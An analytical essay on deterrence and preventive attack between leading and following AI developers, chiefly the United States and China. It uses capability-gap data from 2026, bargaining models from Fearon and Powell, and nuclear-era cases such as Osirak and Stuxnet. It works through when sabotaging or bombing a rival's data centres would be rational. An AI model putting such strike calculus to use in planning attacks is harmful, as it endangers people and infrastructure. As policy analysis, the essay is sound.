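# Deterrence and Retaliation Between AI Developers of Unequal Capability

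## Leaders, followers and the meaning of deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from an act by convincing the rival that the act will fail or that the harm to itself will outweigh the gain. Strategists developed most of the vocabulary during the Cold War to describe two nuclear powers that could each destroy the other. Researchers and officials now apply it to the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence, where the two sides are rarely equal. At any given time, one developer or state has the more capable AI (the leader) and another is behind (the follower), whether or not it is catching up. A leader can hurt a follower by refusing to sell it chips or by cutting off its access to the leader's models. A follower can copy or steal those models, or sabotage the data centres that run them. Each side has some reason to hold back because the other can retaliate.

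The stakes are high because AI development may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that AI progress could upset the balance of power between nations, for instance by giving one of them a decisive military advantage, and that countries might therefore take substantial action to interfere with each other's projects.

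Among states, the United States leads and China follows. Among companies, a few American firms trade first place every few months, with Chinese firms behind them.

### The gap in late 2026

The gap between the United States and China is probably around six months, and most of the evidence suggests that it has widened since July. The longest record comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The scores for mid-2026 fit this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2, almost the same as the 153.4 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November.

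In July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at one kind of coding test. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the model had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released better ones.

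In the newest figures, from late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article cites a September estimate that open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, many of them Chinese) were three to six months behind. It suggests that this lag could grow to nine months if Chinese firms keep losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

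Some published gaps look far smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* said that Stanford University's AI Index had the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March and described the gap as "effectively closed". These are differences in test scores, and a few percent on a test can correspond to months of work. Results also depend on the test: Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported in June that a Norwegian researcher, Håvard Tveit Ihle, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the Chinese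 model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Six months is a reasonable middle figure, but a government that wanted to believe in three or nine could find support for either, and judging how far a rival has got is itself a strategic problem.

The gap in cyber capability should be measured separately, since cyber is the skill a developer would most likely use to harm another. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In the summer, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

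Among the top companies the gaps are shorter and less stable. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026 OpenAI's best model stood at 161.3 and Anthropic's at 161.0, well within the margin of error. Google was at 155.1 with a model from February. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so Google's six-point deficit amounts to around five months of progress, though some of that gap only reflects who released a model last. The tie at the top persisted into the autumn, when Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Meta at 48. Those scores come from an earlier version of the Intelligence Index and are not comparable with the 65 and 47 above.

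These scores cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies also hold models back, so the real ranking may differ from the public one.

### Why the two levels mix

Companies racing within one country answer to the same legal system. If one American firm breaks into another's servers, the victim can sue and the police can make arrests. No court has comparable authority over the United States and China, and a dispute between a Chinese company and an American one quickly draws in their governments.

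The clearest current case is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which lets a follower pick up abilities without repeating all of the leader's work. According to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot of running an unauthorised distillation operation against its models, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on any company found guilty of stealing intellectual property. The Korea Times reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of the same practice on September 8. Several of the leading Chinese labs deny relying on it. By November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had extended the accusation from companies to the Chinese state, writing in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that "Beijing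 is using stolen intelligence to close the gap."

Governments also restrict what their own companies may do. On June 12 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone, Hindustan Times reported. Access returned on July 1. The House Homeland Security Committee describes Chinese developers as running heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing power, and it cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A government can also use what its companies build for spying or war, even if the companies object.

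Developers can be blamed for uses of their models that they don't control. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks using a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The tool was open-source, so its origin is weak evidence of who used it, but the committee presents the breaches as an early warning about Chinese AI.

All this makes it harder to direct threats at the right party. Washington may punish Beijing for something Moonshot did on its own, and Anthropic's promises about how its models will be used cannot bind the American government.

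### The terms

*Deterrence by punishment* discourages an act by threatening retaliation. For example, a state might warn that it will black out the data centres of anyone who sabotages its own. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. The same state might spread its computing over twenty guarded sites so that no single attack can stop its work.

A small inequality shows how the two differ. Let *G* be what the attacker gains if the attack succeeds and *p* the chance that it does. Let *C* be the cost of the retaliation and *q* the chance that the retaliation comes. An attacker who weighs nothing else goes ahead when

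*p* × *G* > *q* × *C*

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of winning something worth 10 and a 20% chance of provoking retaliation that would inflict a loss of 20. The expected gain is 5 and the expected loss is 4, so the attack goes ahead. Denial lowers the expected gain, which falls to 3 if better security cuts the chance of success to 30%. Punishment raises the expected loss, which reaches 10 if the attacker comes to believe that the chance of retaliation is 50%. Either change alone would be enough to deter this attack.

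*Retaliation* is harm done in response to a rival's act. It can be in the same domain or another, as when a state that has lost access to foreign chips stops exporting the minerals that chipmakers need. Retaliation is a sign that deterrence has failed at least once, because a threat of punishment that works never has to be carried out.

Preventive and preemptive attacks are easy to confuse. A state launches a *preventive attack* to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and may do so even if the rival has no hostile plans. For example, it might wreck a half-built data centre because the AI that the rival will train there in two years would outclass its own. A state launches a *preemptive attack* because it believes the rival is about to strike first. It might, for instance, disable the rival's military networks tonight because it has intelligence that the rival will attack the state's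 networks tomorrow.

A *second strike* is retaliation after absorbing an attack. A state might be able to carry one out if it kept cyber weapons and copies of its best models at hidden sites that would survive the loss of its main data centres. If a state threatens punishment without this ability, it gives its rival a reason to attack first and destroy its means of retaliating.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and keep doing so. A state would have one if its AI could locate and disable every other country's nuclear forces and block every attempt to rebuild them. Whether AI can provide such a lead is one of the main disagreements in the field. Some deterrence schemes are designed around the possibility that it can. In one, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Stokes (2026)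 is more doubtful, arguing in *Superpowers and AGI* that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no side sees a pressing reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Two states with well-hidden missile submarines, for example, can take an hour to check whether an alarm is false, because neither loses its ability to retaliate by waiting.

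### Being caught and being left behind

Leaders and followers fear different things. Leaders fear that followers will catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee, for example, warns that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Its main evidence is a report from an American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is still close to six months, but the committee thinks a lead of that size provides less safety now that anyone can download the follower's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) similarly treats the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before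 comparable abilities spread without the same safeguards.

A follower fears being left behind for good. Being six months late is tolerable in an ordinary industry, where the market is still open when the follower arrives, but not if the lead compounds. According to The Decoder, OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models are already speeding up their own research. If that effect becomes strong enough, the side with the better AI might also improve faster. If that side reached a decisive strategic advantage, the follower would have no later chance to catch up. The worst outcome for a company is bankruptcy or a forced sale, but a state can't leave the competition in either of those ways.

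It is unclear how strongly China's leaders feel this fear. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but he does not think it guides the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps it never will. Both fears can also arise in the same country. Stokes advises Washington to take a leader's precaution, an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and also a follower's, preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

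A shrinking gap alarms the leader and a growing one alarms the follower, so no size of lead reassures both. Fear also makes the follower harder to deter. If it expects permanent subordination, its gain from a successful attack includes avoiding that disaster, so *G* might be 100 instead of 10. Even with both the improved security and the credible retaliation from the earlier example, its expected gain is then 30 against an expected loss of 10, so threats that would deter a calm rival no longer deter it.

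A threat of retaliation can calm an unequal rivalry by making an attack likely to do the attacker more harm than good. But the means of retaliating look much like the means of attacking, so a leader that sees a follower acquire them may decide to destroy them while it still can. Which effect prevails depends on how much each side believes it stands to lose by waiting, and on whether the power to retaliate would survive a first strike.

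## Why a shift in power creates a motive to attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rivals who can foresee roughly how a war would end should do better by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney imagines two countries, Strongland and Weakville, where Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war between them. If Weakville hands over 80% of the expected spoils, both are better off than if they had fought. When real states fight anyway, it is often because they disagree about the odds, since each hides its weaknesses and exaggerates its resolve. But states can also fight when neither is bluffing, if one of them is about to become much stronger.

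### The commitment problem

Suppose a state is weak today and expects to be strong soon. It would gladly promise to keep today's terms after it has grown, because the promise might spare it an attack. But once it is strong, it will be able to demand better terms, and no court or world government can make it keep that promise. Its rival expects this and may decide to fight while its own odds are still good. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

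Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. For example, a government might expect a rival with superintelligence to dictate the terms of trade or the status of a disputed island without fighting. Both sides can know exactly how strong the other is, and that the other wants to avoid war, and still fail to make a deal, so diplomacy that clears up misunderstandings would not be enough to prevent war.

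Fearon adds that the declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to bigger demands, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack now. A secure second-strike capability might partly substitute for this commitment, because a state that expects to keep its power to retaliate, however strong its rival becomes, loses less by waiting.

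### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 1 per period, a period being the time between one chance to bargain or attack and the next. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so 1 next period is worth 0.9 today and the whole stream is worth 10. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize forever. The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.7 and a war next period with probability 0.4. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 3.

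If the declining side attacks today, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4. If it waits, the rising side can give it at most this period's entire prize, worth 1. Next period the rising side will offer only as much as the declining side could get by fighting then, which is 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the declining side attacks. Both sides would have been better off splitting the prize evenly forever, for 5 each, but nothing would have made the rising side keep splitting it.

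If the odds fall only from 0.7 to 0.68, fighting next period would be worth 3.8, so peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 4.42. That is more than the 4 from fighting now, so the declining side waits. It would attack now if its odds were going to fall below about 0.63.

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If the declining side's odds fell from 0.7 to 0.4 in 15 steps of 0.02, it would end up just as weak as in the fast case, but attacking would not be better than waiting in any period.

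Fearon's general condition for an attack is

*δ* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c* × (1 − *δ*)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and next period, *δ* is the discount factor and *c* is the declining side's cost of war. In the fast case, the left side is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.03. In the slow case, the left side is slightly negative. The formula holds only if the declining side would gain by fighting next period, which in the fast case requires a cost of 4 or less.

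A threat of retaliation works by raising that cost.

| Odds next period | Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Most that peace is worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 3 | 4 | 4.42 | Wait |
| 0.40 | 3 | 4 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.40 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.40 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Wait |

Raising the threatened harm from 3 to 4 barely strengthens deterrence. It lowers the value of attacking by 1, but it also lowers the value of peace by 0.9, because a side that would lose more from war has to accept worse terms next period. Beyond 4, the declining side would accept zero next period rather than fight, so further increases in harm make attacking worse without making peace any worse. Once the harm passes 6, attacking is worth less than the 1 on offer this period, and the threat deters even in the fast case. A weak threat of retaliation can therefore leave a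 rivalry about as dangerous as it was before, even though a strong one would prevent the attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the result. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. In one version of the model, war destroys a share *d* of the prize and the declining side's odds fall by Δ. Very patient states then fight if

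Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

A drop of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning, within one period, is enough to cause a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, but no drop is large enough to cause a war that would destroy half of it.

Whether the declining side attacks also depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's version the declining side makes them, whereas in the worked example the rising side does. If the declining side made the offers in the worked example, and war would cost the rising side 3 as well, the rising side would settle next period for the 3 it could win by fighting (0.6 × 10 − 3). That would leave 7 for the declining side, so peace would be worth up to 7.3 to it and it would not attack. Making the offers would not help the declining side against a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, because a rival certain to win at no cost to itself has no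 reason to settle for less than everything.

Powell shows that preemptive attacks follow the same logic. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its rival, and the odds of winning shift at once. Powell also describes a separate reason for war, which is that arming indefinitely to deter a rival would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. In an AI rivalry, the equivalent burden might be matching the other side's spending on computing every year.

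### The leader's motive and the follower's

Either side can be the one whose relative power is declining. The worked example fits a leader whose follower is catching up quickly, because the leader would probably win a confrontation now but might lose one later.

A follower facing a leader about to pull away is in a different position because its odds are already poor. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning today and none next period. If attacking reduces its payoff by 3, an attack is worth 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0, while waiting is worth up to 1, so it waits. If it can use sabotage that reduces its payoff by only 1, attacking is worth 2, so it attacks. Fear can also lead it to attack. If the follower values domination by the leader at −10 instead of zero, and expects the same fate after a lost war, an attack that reduces its payoff by 3 is worth 3 − 7 − 3 = −7. Waiting is worth at most 1 − 9 = −8,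 so it attacks even though it expects to lose.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case against racing on this second situation. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would rationally see an American project as a threat to their existence. Those rivals might judge a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, to be less risky than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this danger while racing only if its rivals did not know what was at stake, the project stayed secret, or the rivals believed they might win the race themselves. If they are right about the last condition, a rival close behind is less likely to attack than one that has lost hope of catching up.

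Delaney describes the commitment problem. A rival's superintelligence would be tolerable, even attractive, if its owner could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any such promise, because by definition nobody could punish it.

A version of the follower's motive has already appeared in Washington, where Stokes's August 2026 report considers what the United States could do if China were about to get AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the options include sabotage by cyberattack, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and finally missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous choice. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. Whatever the answer, the model gives China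 the same motive, and China has more reason to feel it today because the United States is ahead. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in its editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons.

Companies have a milder version of the problem. Fearon's argument depends on there being no third party that can enforce agreements, but courts can enforce agreements between two American developers. A licence or merger contract can still bind the stronger firm after it has pulled ahead. An American and a Chinese developer can rely much less on a contract, because either government could overrule it.

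### How likely a preventive attack is

The most systematic estimate comes from a working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The later version for the think tank RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables behind these conclusions in *Import AI 430*.

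The motive to attack starts with an expected shift in the balance of power, which the worked example represents as a fall from 0.7 to 0.4. The pressure to attack is greatest when the shift is large, fast and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to risk an attack.

The motive to attack also depends on how effective the available attacks are. The worked example favours attacking because it assumes that victory settles the matter forever, whereas bombing a data centre might only delay a rival. Suppose a successful strike secures the prize for three periods. The prize yields 2.71 over that time, so a 70% chance of it is worth 1.9, which is less than the cost of the strike.

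The third variable is how much a government would lose by attacking, which ranges from the expense of a cyber operation to the damage from a nuclear exchange. These losses differ so much between methods that a government could rule out bombing and still find sabotage attractive.

Finally, Burdette and Demelash include how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. They count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict. Fearon's model assumes that the rising side will press its advantage. Suppose instead that it might leave the declining side with half the prize, worth 5. If the declining side thinks there is a 50% chance that the rising side will press its advantage, peace is worth up to 3.7 and it attacks. At 40%, peace is worth up to 4.06 and it waits. Small changes in how each government reads the other's intentions can therefore change the decision, so the public exchange over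 bombing data centres can affect whether one of them attacks.

The finding about monopolies makes sense in these terms. A state that already has AGI may have better means of attack and less doubt about what the technology can do. A state trying to stop a rival's AGI has to act on a forecast that might be wrong.

According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Even then, leaders would probably have to believe that the rival was committed to their destruction, that force could stop it, and that the fighting would not escalate into a general war. A leader who doubts any of these has a reason to wait, so the overall probability comes out low.

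*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that introduced MAIM, gives a much more alarming account. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into three claims: China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, it will therefore act to disable the American project, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

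Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also consider covert sabotage, which requires and risks far less than war. War could be very unlikely even if sabotage is quite likely. But they do disagree about who would strike and when. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the follower to act before the leader succeeds, while Burdette and Demelash are more worried about a leader that has already succeeded and wants to remain the only one.

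Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position between these. They write that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it thought its rival would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an *intelligence explosion*, a cycle in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating rate.

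War could start over Taiwan as well as over a data centre. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting.

### Whether AI shifts power fast enough

In the models, power means the ability to win a war, and AI test scores are only loosely related to that ability. The scores also show no sudden shift so far. The American lead has varied since 2023 without a lasting change in either direction, and a government that took Kimi K3's release in July as the start of an irreversible decline would have been wrong by September.

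A state must take several steps to turn a better AI model into greater power. CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Stokes's report, identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and the political effects that follow. These would probably take effect at different speeds. A new cyber weapon could be usable within days, while economic growth needs factories and power plants. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* quotes an expert who thinks a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting AI to military use.

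Sceptics doubt that the military advantage would be decisive even then. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that opponents in war adapt, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve and makes being first worth less than people assume. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), goes further, arguing that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, partly because American nuclear weapons deter attack. In a chapter for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

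People who expect a fast shift mostly argue that AI will speed up its own development, as several developers say it already does. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the current rate. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual improvement would let other states keep up. They think a decisive advantage requires both an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap and a way to defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent.

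The dispute is often about how likely superintelligence is to bring a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney puts the chance above 50% for a country that develops superintelligence alone. A reader who had spent time on the same question replied that it was below 10%, because reliably disabling a nuclear power's means of retaliation is so hard. In the slow case of the worked example, the declining side's odds slip from 0.7 to 0.68. If there is also a 10% chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage next period and leaves it with nothing, peace is worth up to 4.08 and the declining side waits. If that chance is 50%, peace is worth at most 2.71 and it attacks. The switch comes at about 12%, so even someone much closer to the reader's view than to Delaney's could conclude that attacking was rational, provided that the attack cost no more than 3, though attacking a nuclear power could cost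 far more.

The evidence so far suggests that the rivalry between the United States and China fits the slow case better, which gives neither side a strong reason to attack. That could change before any shift in power occurs, because governments act on what they expect. Clark points out that this makes advising them difficult, because leaders who understand how powerful AI might become are better prepared for it but, according to Burdette and Demelash's findings, also more likely to consider an attack.

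## When the stronger side strikes and when it waits

A government with a motive to attack a rival can strike now, wait or drop the idea, and waiting keeps the other two choices open. Waiting suits the stronger side especially well. If its lead is growing, it may be able to do the same harm more easily next year, because its cyber weapons will have improved faster than the rival's defences. The rival may also prove harmless or fail on its own, and the stronger side will have better evidence about what the rival is building. The main danger is that the rival will use the time to hide or harden its programme, or to acquire the means to retaliate.

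### A worked example of timing

Suppose that disabling the rival is worth 10 to the leader. It costs 6 now or 2 in a year, but there is a chance *q* that the rival will by then be able to prevent it, which would leave the leader with nothing. Acting now yields 10 − 6 = 4. Waiting yields (1 − *q*) × (10 − 2), so the leader waits if

(1 − *q*) × 8 > 4

This holds when *q* is below one half. At 30%, waiting is worth 5.6, and at 70% it is worth only 2.4.

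The threshold changes if the rival might be harmless. Suppose the chance of this is 20%, disabling a harmless rival gains nothing, and the leader will learn within the year whether the rival is harmless. Acting now then yields 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2, while waiting yields 0.8 × (1 − *q*) × 8, so the leader waits if *q* is below about 69%. If the chance of harmlessness is 40%, acting now yields 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0, so the leader has no reason to act now whatever *q* is.

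By contrast, the prospect that a rival will learn to retaliate gives the leader a reason to attack sooner. If the rival would use that ability to inflict a loss of 4, waiting yields (1 − *q*) × 8 − *q* × 4, and the leader waits only if *q* is below one third. The ability does protect a follower that already has it.

Suppose the follower would lose 10 if it were disabled. At a *q* of 30% the leader waits, but the follower still faces a 70% chance of being disabled next year, an expected loss of 7. If it could remove that danger today through sabotage, and would lose only 5 even after the leader retaliated, it should go ahead. A threat of retaliation that raised this loss from 5 to 8 would deter it. The same threat would not deter a follower that was certain to be disabled otherwise, which would lose 10 by holding back. The threat works only if a follower that holds back has a decent chance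 of being left alone.

The follower could instead try to raise *q*. If it does this openly, the leader attacks as soon as *q* passes one half, so the lowest expected loss the follower can safely reach is just over 5. If it can hide its progress, so that the leader believes *q* is 40% when it is really 80%, the follower's expected loss falls to 2. A follower therefore gains a lot from secrecy, which also gives the leader a reason to distrust a rival that looks slow.

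### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it knew the Soviet Union was trying to build them. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself about stockpiling atomic bombs and dropping "one on Stalin" (Bas and Coe, 2012, *Arms Diffusion and War*). Senior officials seriously considered a preventive attack. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed one (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*). Yet Truman did nothing to stop the Soviet programme, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Bas and Coe treat his inaction as a puzzle.

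Historians usually say the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons because an attack would have been too difficult and risky. The United States had sent most of its army home, had too few bombs and bombers to cover Soviet targets, and did not know where to aim a smaller strike. Soviet forces could have overrun much of Europe in response. Other historians stress morality. An unprovoked attack would have killed millions of civilians, and officials doubted that the public would support it.

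Bas and Coe think these explanations are incomplete. After the Soviet test, the United States rebuilt its forces in about two years, and it could have done so from 1946 had it wanted the option of preventive war. They suggest that it felt no hurry. American intelligence agencies had generally expected the Soviets to test a bomb by 1953 most likely, with a small chance of 1951 or 1952. In terms of the example, Washington thought that *q* for the coming year was close to zero, so it had no reason to start a war yet.

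The estimate was wrong because the Americans had little information from inside the Soviet programme, didn't know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated their own, and in some cases believed that the United States had cornered the supply of uranium. The Soviets also worked hard to conceal their progress. They delayed their test until they had material for more bombs, because revealing that they could build one before they had an arsenal could have invited an attack. Bas and Coe admit that they cannot determine from their model whether the costs alone would have stopped Truman. The evidence for the cost explanation, such as the lack of preparation for a strike, is equally consistent with a government that had decided not to attack and one that planned to decide later.

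### China's bomb, 1963 and 1964

Washington had better warning of the Chinese bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson's study of the declassified record, reports that President Kennedy's government mounted a large intelligence effort against the programme. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary raids, and American officials discussed military action with Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive's (2001) summary of the study. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Historians disagree about how far Kennedy was pressing for a strike rather than only exploring the idea.

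His successor, Lyndon Johnson, let the test happen, partly because of the likely military consequences of stopping it and partly because officials had come to doubt that a Chinese bomb mattered so much. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study whose planners concluded that American superiority would survive even Chinese intercontinental missiles. They expected China to continue its border skirmishes and support for revolutionaries, and advised that "present policies require no change". Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the department also understood that the bomb was valuable to China as protection against attack.

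In terms of the example, the officials lowered the value of disabling the rival, which had been 10. If that value is only 5, no value of *q* justifies accepting a loss of 6 to strike now. The United States did nothing that delayed China's first bomb test, in October 1964. The planners' forecast turned out well, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

### Reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and it was under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that civilian nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have produced three, four or five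 bombs. Iran, at war with Iraq, had bombed Osirak in 1980 but barely damaged it.

Unlike in the example, the timing favoured striking early. The reactor had not started up, and bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material towards Baghdad. Because an attack would soon be more dangerous, Israel had little to gain from waiting another year for more evidence.

The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, Fuhrmann reports, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. How long the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme is still disputed, because Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it didn't know they existed. Drawing on past cases, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack may halt a programme for a while but can also drive the work into secrecy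 and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

Israel's raid on a Syrian reactor in 2007 went better. The reactor was not yet working, few foreign leaders complained, and Syria bulldozed the remains. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request for the United States to bomb it. He thought the mission would be easy but that bombing a country without warning would cause "severe blowback".

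Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, and neither was close to a bomb, which made both programmes easy to hit. Striking that early also meant acting when the evidence of danger was weakest.

### Stuxnet

Sabotage was a way to put off a decision about bombing. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Both countries knew that Iran was enriching uranium in defiance of the UN Security Council, but an air strike risked a regional war. Sabotage carried less risk and left the option of a strike open.

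Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the time of the worm attack. It replaced them within months, and estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. American officials later blamed Iran for a long series of attacks on the websites of American banks, which many analysts read as retaliation. Those attacks did modest harm to the United States, though the delay caused by the worm was also modest.

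### Iran after June 2025

By 2025, Iran had been able to make weapons-grade uranium quickly for more than a year. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that American intelligence still assessed in March that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon". Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, and the United States then struck three sites.

President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. An early report from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, Associated Press, 2025), and the head of the IAEA took a similar view (Davenport, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2025). American agencies later estimated that Iran would need about a year to build a bomb.

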